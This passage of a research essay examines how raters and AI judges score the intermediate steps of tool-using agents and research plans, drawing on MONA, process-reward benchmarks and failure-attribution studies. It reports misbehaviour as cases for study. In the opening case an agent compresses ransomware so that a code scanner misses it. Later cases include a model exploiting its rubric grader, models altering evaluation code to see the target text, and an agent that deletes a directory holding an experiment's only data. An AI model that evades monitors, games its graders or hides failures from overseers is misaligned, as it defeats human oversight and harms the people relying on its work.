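Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to make money by using a computer. It discovers that it can send ransomware by email, but a scanner that checks outgoing code catches the ransomware. If the developers use the scanner's verdict as part of an ordinary reward, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, making the problem harder to see. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a MONA agent would not learn this, because the rater would not see compressing the code as an improvement, even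 if the rater had never thought of the trick.

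## Rating the actions of tool-using agents

Actions in software are harder to rate than lines of reasoning, partly because an agent's mistakes often change files, accounts or other people's inboxes. Nobody can unsend an email that carries ransomware, for example. A wrong line in a math solution does no damage until someone relies on it, and the model can go back and correct it.

### What changes when steps are actions

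*Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how far back an agent would have to go to rescue a failed run. Going back one step was enough in only 5% of failures, and going back four steps was enough in 24%. Some of these agents may have been unable to do the task at all. Still, a rater who objects only once something has visibly gone wrong will usually be too late to rescue the run.

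The software also responds between steps, with an error message or a page of search results. A rater who reads the response before judging the action that produced it already knows part of the outcome. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tried to avoid this when they had people label 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science. Annotators judged the agent's thought and action but not the response, and marked a step as an error only under three conditions:

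- The agent committed to a decision and did not merely read something.
- The decision was wrong on the evidence available at that point.
- The decision took the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The last condition still requires a forecast, because the annotator has to judge which paths remained open.

Most agent tasks can be done in many valid ways. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking an agent's work against a list of recommended actions. In one task, the agent had to add up the points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in a particular race. GPT-4.1 found the right total but scored 84 out of 100 because it did the addition itself instead of running code. GPT-4.1-mini picked the wrong drivers and got the wrong total, but scored 97. Though this is only one task, it shows that scoring against a list of expected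 actions can penalize a harmless shortcut more than a wrong conclusion.

Other actions are neither right nor wrong. An agent looking for a fact may open five web pages and find it on the last one. Opening the first four wasn't a mistake, but none of them had the answer.

Finally, steps that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Suppose an agent saves a customer list in a project folder while answering a question, and later shares the folder with an outside designer who needs the logo. Both actions are ordinary, but together they leak the list. Rahman and colleagues describe a real run in which an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it found. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost, yet the run counted as solved. They call every step locally reasonable. A careful rater might disagree, since the agent could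 have checked what the directory contained, but the rater would have to know that the check mattered.

### AgentProcessBench

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested how well AI models label the steps of such agents. They took 200 tasks from four existing collections, which cover questions about Wikipedia articles, web research, calls to software functions, and customer service under company policies. Five models, ranging from a small Qwen model to GPT-5, attempted every task. This produced 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps, where a step is one message from the agent, including any tool call in it. People gave each step one of three labels:

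| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and moves the task forward | Calls the right tool, or notices and fixes an earlier error |
| 0 | Reasonable, with little or unclear effect | Opens a valid web address that returns an error |
| −1 | Wrong or harmful | Misreads a result, breaks a policy, or repeats a failed action unchanged |

After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated part of the task. OpenAI's math labels stopped at the first error.

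Two annotators with computer science training labeled each run independently. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.77, and settled the rest by discussion. To make the work easier, the researchers gave them the official solutions and labels proposed by three AI models. This could have influenced the annotators, but their final labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time. A separate group labeled 100 runs without the models' suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps.

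Fan and colleagues don't state whether the annotators saw each task's pass or fail result, but anyone with the official solution and the agent's final answer could usually work it out. The rule about dependent steps also makes annotators follow an error through the rest of the run. The labels are therefore closer to hindsight than foresight ratings.

The AI judges also had conflicting instructions. Fan and colleagues told them to use only what was known at each point. But the same instructions let them give a false statement 0 instead of −1 if nothing later relies on it, which they can learn only from the later steps.

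#### How well the models did

The researchers compared 20 models' labels with the human labels using two measures. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the two labels match. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the model identifies the same first mistake as the annotators, or correctly marks the run as error-free.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
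| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking mode | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Step accuracy overstates how well the models judge steps, because the annotators called roughly six in ten steps correct. A judge that answered +1 every time would score about 60%, more than several of the models did. The models did worse on the longest quarter of runs in each collection, where step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

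The judges had the most trouble with exploration. They tended to call too many steps correct, often giving +1 to steps that people had labeled 0. They also struggled to separate neutral steps from wrong ones. For example, a repeated search may be sensible exploration, a wasteful repeat, or part of a search that has to be exhaustive, and the action looks much the same in each case. Fan and colleagues explain that the usefulness of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, such as when the agent does or doesn't use a page it retrieved. Neutral steps made up only about 3% to 10% of steps in each group of runs, so a judge can handle them badly and still have a respectable overall score.

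#### Why weak agents seem to take more correct steps

The smallest agent, Qwen3-4B, finished the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks. For example, a weak agent might take two good steps, make a bad tool call and stop, while a stronger agent takes four good steps, misreads a page, and then takes five more steps that rely on the misreading. The weak agent has 67% correct steps and the stronger one has 40%, although the stronger one got further before its first mistake. Training an agent on its average step label could therefore teach it to give up early.

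Step labels can still help choose among finished attempts. On the web research tasks, Fan and colleagues had a judge select one of eight attempts, first by whether the attempt seemed successful and then by its step labels. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as the judge, adding the step labels raised the share of solved tasks from 56.6% to 64.2%. These percentages fit a set of just 53 tasks, which would make the gain four tasks. When the judge rated each step without carrying errors forward, the share fell to 50.9%, though a weaker judge did slightly better that way.

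### Comparing whole runs and comparing next actions

A judge can compare two complete runs instead of labeling individual steps. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a test made of about 1,170 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair have the same task and tools, and the judge picks the better one. The tasks involve planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and recognizing when the tools can't help.

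To stop judges from relying on length or style, the researchers made some of the worse runs by changing a few words in a good run without changing its tool calls. A panel of three AI models scored the runs, and people then checked 291 pairs. The two human annotators agreed well, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.71 and 0.86.

The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 was the best at judging refusals, with 84.8%, but got only 45.8% on the hardest planning tasks, where the user changes the request. Beyond about 32,000 tokens, several judges did worse than chance.

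The judges' mistakes followed a pattern. They preferred agents that made needless tool calls over agents that answered directly, and gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. They often failed to penalize a safety violation that came after a long series of helpful steps. So a judge can read the whole record and still miss how harmless and harmful steps combine.

Li and colleagues instead compare possible actions before the agent takes any of them. They train a model to estimate Q, the chance that the task succeeds if the agent takes a given action. The agent proposes three possible tool calls, and the model scores each one by multiplying the estimated Q by its confidence in that estimate. The agent then makes the call with the highest score. An agent's own preference is a poor guide, since at 49% of the decision points they examined, the agent preferred a tool with a lower success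 rate than an available alternative.

A record of a run shows only what happened after the action the agent took, so the researchers had to estimate the value of the alternatives. They did so in three ways:

1. They matched similar situations in past runs and compared how often each choice led to success.
2. They simulated sequences of tool calls with made-up probabilities.
3. They asked a language model to imagine how the task would continue after each choice.

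In the simulation, the value of a sequence is the product of the probabilities that each tool works and that each move from one tool to the next works. Two tools with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, joined by a move with a probability of 0.95, give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68. But the simulation draws the probabilities for every frequently used tool around the same overall success rate, and the probability for each move around how often past agents made it. On average, it therefore favors common sequences, whether or not they are good. Removing the simulation still hurt performance more than removing either of the other sources.

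Across six combinations of task collection and model, the full method solved 49.7% of tasks, compared with 42.8% when the agent proposed only one action, so the model had nothing to compare. GPT-4o judged each task's success from the record, so an agent that misreported its work could have fooled it.

The forecasts were much better for short tasks. The correlation between the predicted and observed differences between two choices was 0.90 on tasks with about three tool calls and 0.31 on tasks with about 13. Forecasts would help most with early choices in long tasks, but those are also the hardest to forecast.

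The three designs use different meanings of a good step:

| Design | What the judge rates | When | What makes a step good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Each step, on a three-level scale | After the run | It contains no error and brings the task closer to success |
| Wang and colleagues | Two whole runs | After the run | Mainly that it contains no error, though no step gets its own score |
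| Li and colleagues | Several possible next actions | Before the action | It is the best choice available, judged by predicted success |

### Finding the step that caused a failure

A rater who has the whole record of a failed run should find the bad step more easily than one who has to spot it before the outcome is known. Research on failure attribution, which means finding the step responsible for a failure, can therefore suggest a limit on how well ratings made in advance work.

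In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 records of failures in systems where several AI agents work together. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours finding these errors, about 27 minutes per record, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. In 2025, the best AI method for identifying the agent that made the error was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step where it happened was right 14.2% of the time. TRAIL, another 2025 collection, added a classification of errors and records that people had annotated using that classification.

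The newest scores are much higher. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. With three current models, this method found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of the records that Zhang and colleagues collected. The table shows the results for one of them, GLM-5.2.

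| Method | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole record at once | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Model reads step by step and stops at the first mistake | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Model repeatedly picks the half that contains the mistake | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% |

All three models found the exact step more often when they saw only the record so far than when they saw all of it. Extra information can't hurt an ideal judge, so the models must be using the full record badly, perhaps because it is long. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 found the step in only about 30% of cases in one part of the same collection, even when they were given the correct answer to the task.

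The limit on how well a rater can judge steps in advance is therefore loose. The rater's question is also easier in one respect, since they only have to decide whether a step is bad, not which of several bad steps was decisive. But if a method designed to find the decisive step misses it about half the time with the full record, the same models are unlikely to rate steps reliably before the results arrive.

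Higher scores on other collections need careful interpretation. Who&When Pro, a newer collection, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's makers took successful runs, inserted an error in each, and kept those that then failed. Each failure therefore has a definite cause, and Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 76% to 80% of a sample. But inserted errors can leave traces that make them easier to find. In one group of these runs, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found the error 99.7% of the time by picking the last step that contained reasoning.

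Rahman and colleagues studied naturally occurring failures in runs of 20 to 200 steps. They asked six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each run. No judge found it in more than 26.8% of software engineering runs or 32.3% of computer-use runs. They then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the human labels, and it did better than all six. Using Scout to choose among several attempts raised the success rate on terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%, but the gain on software bugs was only 2.4 points. So the judges' difficulty comes partly from a lack of practice with feedback, as Kahneman and Klein would expect.

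A rater can score every step an agent takes fairly and still miss a failure caused by a step the agent left out. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed customer service tasks to find the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Most failures contained no such change, because the agent had left something out.

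### How large a step should be

The developer decides what counts as one step. Gritta and colleagues count each call to a model or tool, but a rater could also judge a whole stage of the work. Small steps are easier to check one by one, but they don't show the overall plan.

Suppose an agent moves a shop's order database to a new server in 40 commands. It copies the database, checks that the copy opens, directs the website to the new server, and deletes the old database. A rater can easily confirm that each command names the right server and does what the agent claims. But the website keeps taking orders for an hour between the copy and the switch, so deleting the old database destroys those orders. To catch this, a rater judging the deletion has to remember when the agent made the copy.

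If the whole move is one step, the rater can see that the agent never paused the orders. But they have to review 40 commands at once, and if they rate the step after the agent finishes it, the orders are already lost. A larger step can also contain an entire hack, which one-step training doesn't prevent.

Smaller steps don't necessarily give more reliable labels over a whole task. If a rater judges each of the 40 commands correctly 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that every label is right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. A rater who judges five larger stages correctly 85% of the time has nearly the same chance, 44%. Errors are also rarer among small steps. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a set of about 5,000 computer-use steps, of which only about 500 are errors, so a judge that approved every step would be right 90% of the time but miss every error.

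Developers can collect ratings for both single steps and the smaller goals they serve. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) groups more than 67,000 human step labels under about 2,800 smaller goals in over 300 computer tasks, roughly nine per task. Developers can also have raters judge the agent's plan as a separate step. Before the agent touches the database, the rater reads "copy, switch, delete" and can ask what happens to orders that arrive between those steps. The rater then checks each command against the approved plan, which takes less foresight than judging the command alone. This works only if the agent writes a plan detailed enough to show the problem and then follows it, but agents often have to change their plans when the software responds unexpectedly.

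## Research decisions and multi-day projects

A researcher who approves a project idea may wait months to see whether it worked, and rarely learns how the rejected ideas would have turned out. Choosing an idea or the next experiment is also an intermediate step, but its result arrives so late that any rating of the choice has to be a forecast.

Testing such forecasts requires rating a set of ideas and then carrying them out, including the ones that looked weak. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.

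### Forty-three ideas carried out

The ideas came from the group's 2024 study. Experts wrote some, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the others. All proposed new ways of prompting language models and were small enough to carry out in three months. Reviewers had already scored the written proposals from 1 to 10.

Each of 43 researchers then received a random idea on a topic they had chosen, without learning its source. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They spent 103 hours on average, wrote a short paper and handed over their code. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. The finished projects received 181 reviews from 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas.

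| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. After execution, their scores fell significantly more and ended lower on all four. This final difference is not significant on any measure when each idea counts once. Counting all 181 reviews separately makes it significant on every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study shows that reviewers overestimated the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better.

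The reviewers' average forecast for the human ideas was close, at 4.83 for effectiveness before the projects and 4.78 after. But the correlation between the two scores was only 0.02, so the forecasts gave almost no indication of which ideas would work. For the AI ideas, the correlation was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement, so the more exciting AI proposals tended to become less exciting projects. With only 24 ideas, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the reviewers may have had some skill that the study could not detect.

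### Why the AI ideas fell further

The agent's method of choosing ideas is one likely cause. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had it write 4,000 ideas per topic and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 200. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, and an idea earned one point for each win. The researchers picked this judge because it was the best at telling accepted from rejected submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, with 71.4% accuracy compared with 61.1% for GPT-4o. The filter therefore selected ideas by predicted reviewer approval. For a second set, one of the researchers picked the best AI ideas by hand, also based on how good they looked on paper.

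Picking the idea with the highest forecast out of many favors ideas whose forecasts are too high, even if nobody intends to mislead. If the true quality of ideas and the judge's errors vary by the same amount, then on average only half of the winning idea's forecast lead over the others is real.

The filter probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because it was poor at predicting people's judgments. In 2024, Si and colleagues tested the judge on the best- and worst-rated quarters of the ideas. It sorted 53.3% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

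Chance may also have contributed. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. When someone rates the same thing again, unusually high or low scores tend to move closer to the average. If both groups had returned to the averages for all AI ideas and all human ideas, this would account for about 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which the AI ideas fell further.

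The reviewers' comments suggest another cause, which is that they scored the value of success without multiplying it by the chance of success. Before execution, they often wrote that a proposal would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded. Suppose idea A would be worth 8 if it worked and has a 20% chance of working, while idea B would be worth 5 and has a 70% chance. A failure is worth 2. A reviewer who assumes success prefers A, but B has the higher expected value, at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1 compared with 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 for A.

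Some AI proposals also promised work that was impractical within the study. Six included human evaluations, for example by native speakers of several languages, which the researchers carrying out the proposals replaced with automatic scoring. One reviewer had called such an evaluation a possible major contribution. Leaving out these six ideas hardly changed the results, however. After the ideas were carried out, reviewers also noticed weak comparisons, poor experimental design and high computing costs, which they had seldom mentioned when they read the proposals.

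If a developer had used the earlier scores as approval, even one-step training would have rewarded the agent for writing more ideas of this kind.

Newer comparisons cover later models but measure something different. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), blind reviewers rated AI proposals below published 2026 papers on every measure, by 20 points on expected success but only 4 on presentation. This reverses the 2024 ranking, but the papers' ideas had already held up in experiments. The reviewers also flagged 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so many may have guessed the source. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar pattern in economics, where AI-written research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.90 in execution quality.

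### What grant reviewers can predict

Reviewers of grant applications also rate research before it happens. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, compared reviewers' scores with the later output of more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents, even after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' track records.

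Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (2016) and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20 percent, because NIH now funds few applications below that level. Within this group, the scores poorly predicted which grants would produce more.

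The two analyses are compatible. A score can separate strong applications from weak ones and still fail to rank the strong ones. If scores and results had a correlation of 0.30 across all applications, and both followed a normal distribution, the correlation within the top fifth would be only about 0.15. Raters of AI research face the same difficulty as the system improves, because once most of its proposals are sensible, the remaining differences are the ones raters judge least accurately.

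Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications from projects that NIH eventually funded. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. Again, the applications were all fairly strong, which makes agreement harder to find.

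Reviewers agree more when they can see results. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves and checked whether one half's best and worst quarters matched the other half's scores. The halves agreed on 56.1% of the ideas in the 2024 study. The same measure was 66.0% for complete papers at NeurIPS 2021, another machine learning conference, and 71.9% for ICLR 2024. Results give reviewers better evidence, but they may also cause a shared outcome bias, and agreement rates alone can't separate the two effects.

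### AI forecasts of experiments

An AI system could make these forecasts instead, and in machine learning a computer can check many of them within hours. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) collected 288 ideas for improving or worsening solutions to eight past data science competitions, and analyzed 269 of them. Five current models read each idea and the resulting code change, then predicted the new score.

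| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Correct direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, the idea a model ranks highest achieves, on average, a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain. For Opus 5.5 this is √0.49, or 70%. Every model underestimated the size of large changes. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. The models did not overrate their own ideas.

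These figures probably overstate how well the models judge research. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, to get a wide spread of results. A predictor can therefore score well partly by recognizing changes that were meant to be harmful. A system choosing among its own proposals, all meant to help, has a narrower range to judge, as grant reviewers do among the highest-scoring proposals. The models were also not in training, so no idea was rewarded for getting a high prediction.

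Records of past experiments help a model predict which new ones will do well more than longer reasoning does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave Claude Opus 5 such records in five research settings and asked it to rank new experiments. The average rank correlation with the real results, where 1 is a perfect order, rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them. In one of these settings they tried 13 models, and the weakest with records (0.64) did better than the strongest without (0.62). More reasoning raised one model's correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

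Records from other settings also helped, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test, but they can mislead. For example, switching to Muon, an optimizer (a method for adjusting a model during training), improved results in several settings. A simple formula that averaged similar past results therefore predicted that a variant of Muon would help in the Nanochat setting. The variant made the result worse because Nanochat was already using Muon.

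These are forecasts of a score that a program can compute after every experiment, and developers can also use such scores as training labels. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes 11,488 pairs of ideas, labeled by benchmark results, for training small models to pick the better idea in advance. There is no such label for whether a research question is worth asking.

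AI judges do less well when they have only the text of an idea. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, took 26 early versions of research ideas and paired two continuations of each. One was the version the original researchers went on to carry out, with its results removed, and the other was a model's untested rewrite, produced in one attempt. On novelty, the judge preferred the real version in 19 pairs and the rewrite in 3. On feasibility, it preferred the rewrite in 16 pairs and the real version in 8. It rated the rewrite higher overall in ten pairs.

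This is not an error rate, because the researchers' version isn't necessarily the better idea. A second test suggests why such a judge is easy to impress. When Li and Chen let a judge search the literature before judging novelty, the real versions' lead shrank to 13 to 9. The search found work that overlapped with the real versions' specific claims, while several rewrites made claims too vague to match anything. A system trained on this judge's approval could therefore learn to make vague claims.

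### Rubrics written from finished papers

Instead of asking for an overall forecast, developers can give a judge a rubric, a list of features that a good plan should have. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, produced thousands of rubrics by having a model read published papers. For each paper, it wrote a research goal, ten rubric items and a reference solution. The researchers then trained another model to write research plans, without running any experiments:

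reward = share of rubric items satisfied − penalty for a plan over 750 words

A frozen copy of the untrained model graded the plans against the rubric. Checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing the plan, so even this copy could give a useful signal. Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts judging each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and chose it 73% of the time when asked which would produce better results. But nobody carried out the plans, so the 73% reflects the experts' predictions. The experts usually found the trained model's plans less feasible and less clear to execute.

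A rubric taken from a finished paper contains information that nobody had when the project began. Goel and colleagues tried to limit this by telling the model to leave out outcome numbers that no one could predict. However, the choice of items can still reveal what worked. For example, one goal is to find an automated way to improve the documentation that AI systems read when they use software tools. Some rubric items repeat the stated requirements, such as full automation. Another requires the method to decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions of the documentation. This requirement is not in the goal, and a supervisor at the start of the project might not have thought of it.

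This kind of hindsight differs from the kind that MONA excludes. The outcome comes from another team's project, which the system in training can't influence, so the rubric doesn't reward the system for setting up a later hack. The rubric's standards come from earlier projects, much as an experienced adviser's do.

Rubrics drawn from published papers are biased toward one team's solution. A plan that solves the documentation problem in another way loses a point for lacking the stopping rule. The experts rated 84% of the items as at least necessary for a good plan, which suggests that most weren't arbitrary, but they might not have listed the same items themselves. Published papers also leave out most failed attempts, as Li and Chen point out, so these rubrics are of little use for judging whether an AI can recognize a dead end.

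Where a rubric comes from matters less when the task is to repeat known work. PaperBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark, tests whether AI agents can replicate published machine learning papers, and the papers' authors helped write its rubrics. These rubrics are supposed to include the outcome, because the goal is to reproduce it.

Even with the rubrics, the trained model learned to exploit its grader. After about 120 training steps, scores from the frozen copy that graded it kept rising, while scores from a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, began to fall behind. The later plans contained more superfluous detail. The researchers used the version from step 100.

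### What days of delay change

Raters get less practice when results are slow. A researcher who spends three months on each project sees the results of four ideas a year, too few to learn which early signs are reliable. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that AI forecasters face the same problem. The table compares their five settings, with the computing time per experiment calculated from their totals.

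| Research setting | GPU-hours per experiment | Past records available | Rank correlation without records | Rank correlation with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a model run faster | 16 | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Training a small language model | 18 | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Teaching mathematics to a small model | 37 | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Training a diffusion model | 72 | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
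| Reinforcement learning on code | 407 | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The experiments that needed the most compute had the fewest records and the worst forecasts. The five settings differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the shortage of records made the forecasts worse. The shortage would be hard to fix, though, because each new record for these experiments takes hundreds of GPU-hours.

Developers can avoid forecasting results by keeping experiments short. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained a model to propose ideas and used the real results as its reward. In one task they capped each run at 25 minutes and tested 128 ideas at a time on 1,024 GPUs. The average idea improved, but the best idea did not. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. During early development,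 models also repeatedly changed the code so that they could see the text they were supposed to predict, and the researchers had to rewrite the evaluation.

A 25-minute run gives only a forecast, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, as Si and colleagues acknowledge. Longer projects can't supply rewards this way. In another task, Si and colleagues tested 256 ideas per training update. If each idea took a person 103 hours, as in the 2025 study, one update would need about 26,000 hours of expert work, or 13 years for one person working full time.

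Delay also makes a wrong decision more wasteful, because weeks of experiments can build on a bad research idea. Early decisions therefore deserve more effort to rate. Examining an idea for eight hours saves time on average if it lowers the chance of wasting a 103-hour project by more than about eight percentage points. Proposal reviewers in the 2024 study spent 32 minutes on each review.

There are too many later decisions to judge this way. An agent that takes one action a minute for three days takes 4,320 actions, and a rater who spends 30 seconds on each needs 36 hours to read them. In practice the rater reads a sample or a summary. If the agent writes the summary, it can gain by leaving out the failures, as it could with the installation log.

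Li and Chen propose recording a project as a chain of results, conclusions, problems and revisions, with evidence cited for every change to the idea. A person could then check in minutes whether a conclusion follows from the result it cites, without predicting how the project will end. They have tested this only in a pilot with three ideas. The judge preferred the output of two simpler methods every time, although those methods also produced more than twice as much text. The checks would catch an unsupported conclusion, but an agent could pass all of them and still spend three days on a question that wasn't worth asking.

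## Steps that no rater understands

The reviewers of research proposals forecast badly, but they could at least follow what each proposal was trying to do. When a system is good enough, experts may not understand its step even when they see it. The best-known example is Move 37 by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo played it in March 2016, in the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

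### Move 37

AlphaGo placed a black stone in a mostly open area on the right side of the board. One commentator called the move very strange, and his colleague thought it was a mistake. Google Arts & Culture recounts that a commentator suggested they were seeing "an original move" while he checked his screens for an error. Lee left the room for a while, took nearly 15 minutes to reply, and eventually lost the game. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, found the move odd at first and then beautiful.

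AlphaGo's first neural network could have predicted this reaction. Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, told Haikara in an interview that this network learned to imitate the moves human experts prefer. AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play Move 37 at about one in 10,000. It played the move anyway because other parts of the program looked ahead and estimated who would win. Those parts had learned from the results of games AlphaGo played against itself.

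Suppose instead that strong players had scored every move in training without seeing the rest of the game, and that AlphaGo had learned only from those scores. A rater might think that Move 37 lowered Black's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.45 when the move actually raised it to 0.54. The move would score −0.05, and training would make it even rarer. Rewarding wins would correct this error over many games, because the move would win more often than the raters expected, but one-step training on approval would never correct it.

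The admiration that followed is weaker evidence than it seems, because the admirers knew who had won. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an analysis of the match, points out that the move did not win the game by itself. Expert commentators put Lee ahead for several stretches afterward, while AlphaGo's estimates reportedly showed a steady advantage for AlphaGo. No stronger player was available to settle which assessment was right.

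Other strange moves in the match turned out differently. Lee won the fourth game after a real blunder by AlphaGo. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made the mistake at move 79 and that its estimates did not reflect it until about move 87. In the fifth game, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo played an early move that looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea.

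### When the goal may be wrong

In Go, these doubts matter little to the training because the rules determine who won. A move that wins more games is better, whether or not anyone understands it. Most tasks have no rules that determine success in this way.

Suppose an agent manages a hospital's appointments and earns reward for shortening the average recorded wait. It starts sending some patients for a blood test before their first appointment, and the recorded wait falls. The test might give doctors the information they need to treat patients on the first visit. Or the hospital's software might count the test as the start of treatment and stop recording the wait, while the patients wait as long as before. The agent earns the same reward in both cases.

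A hospital could investigate and find out, but *MONA* is about cases where an investigation would fail. When a system earns a high reward with a strategy nobody understands, the strategy may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that has led into unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer measures what the designers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues say we can't assume people will notice such a situation or know which explanation is right.

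Their method avoids the question by rewarding only steps whose use the rater can see. In Filan's interview, Lindner adds that the early steps of a hack usually look weird for the task, so the rater scores them low. But Move 37 looked weird too, and a rater who marks down whatever makes no sense will reject good surprises as well as bad ones.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often a surprise is good and how much a bad one costs. If a good incomprehensible strategy gains G, a bad one loses H, and a fraction *p* of them are good, allowing them pays only if

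p × G > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (G + H)

If the harm *H* from a hidden exploit is 20 times the gain from a good strategy, approving strategies that raters don't understand is worthwhile only if at least 95% of them are good. In a Go game, *H* is almost zero, so rejecting them is a bad trade. For open-ended work, nobody knows the share of good strategies, *p*, and it isn't a fixed property of the task. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so *p* falls when exploits are easier to find than real improvements.

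### Whether judging is easier than devising

Farquhar and colleagues still expect that an agent limited in this way could exceed human ability, because people can evaluate plans they could not have produced. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes less than a minute, but finding the factors of 8,633 takes longer. An agent can propose thousands of plans and learn which ones the raters favor, including some that no rater would have thought of.

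Raters can also spend far longer judging a step than the agent will spend choosing it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from tournaments or entire research projects, since training doesn't have to happen in real time. A panel of experts might spend a week judging a choice that the agent then learns to make in a second.

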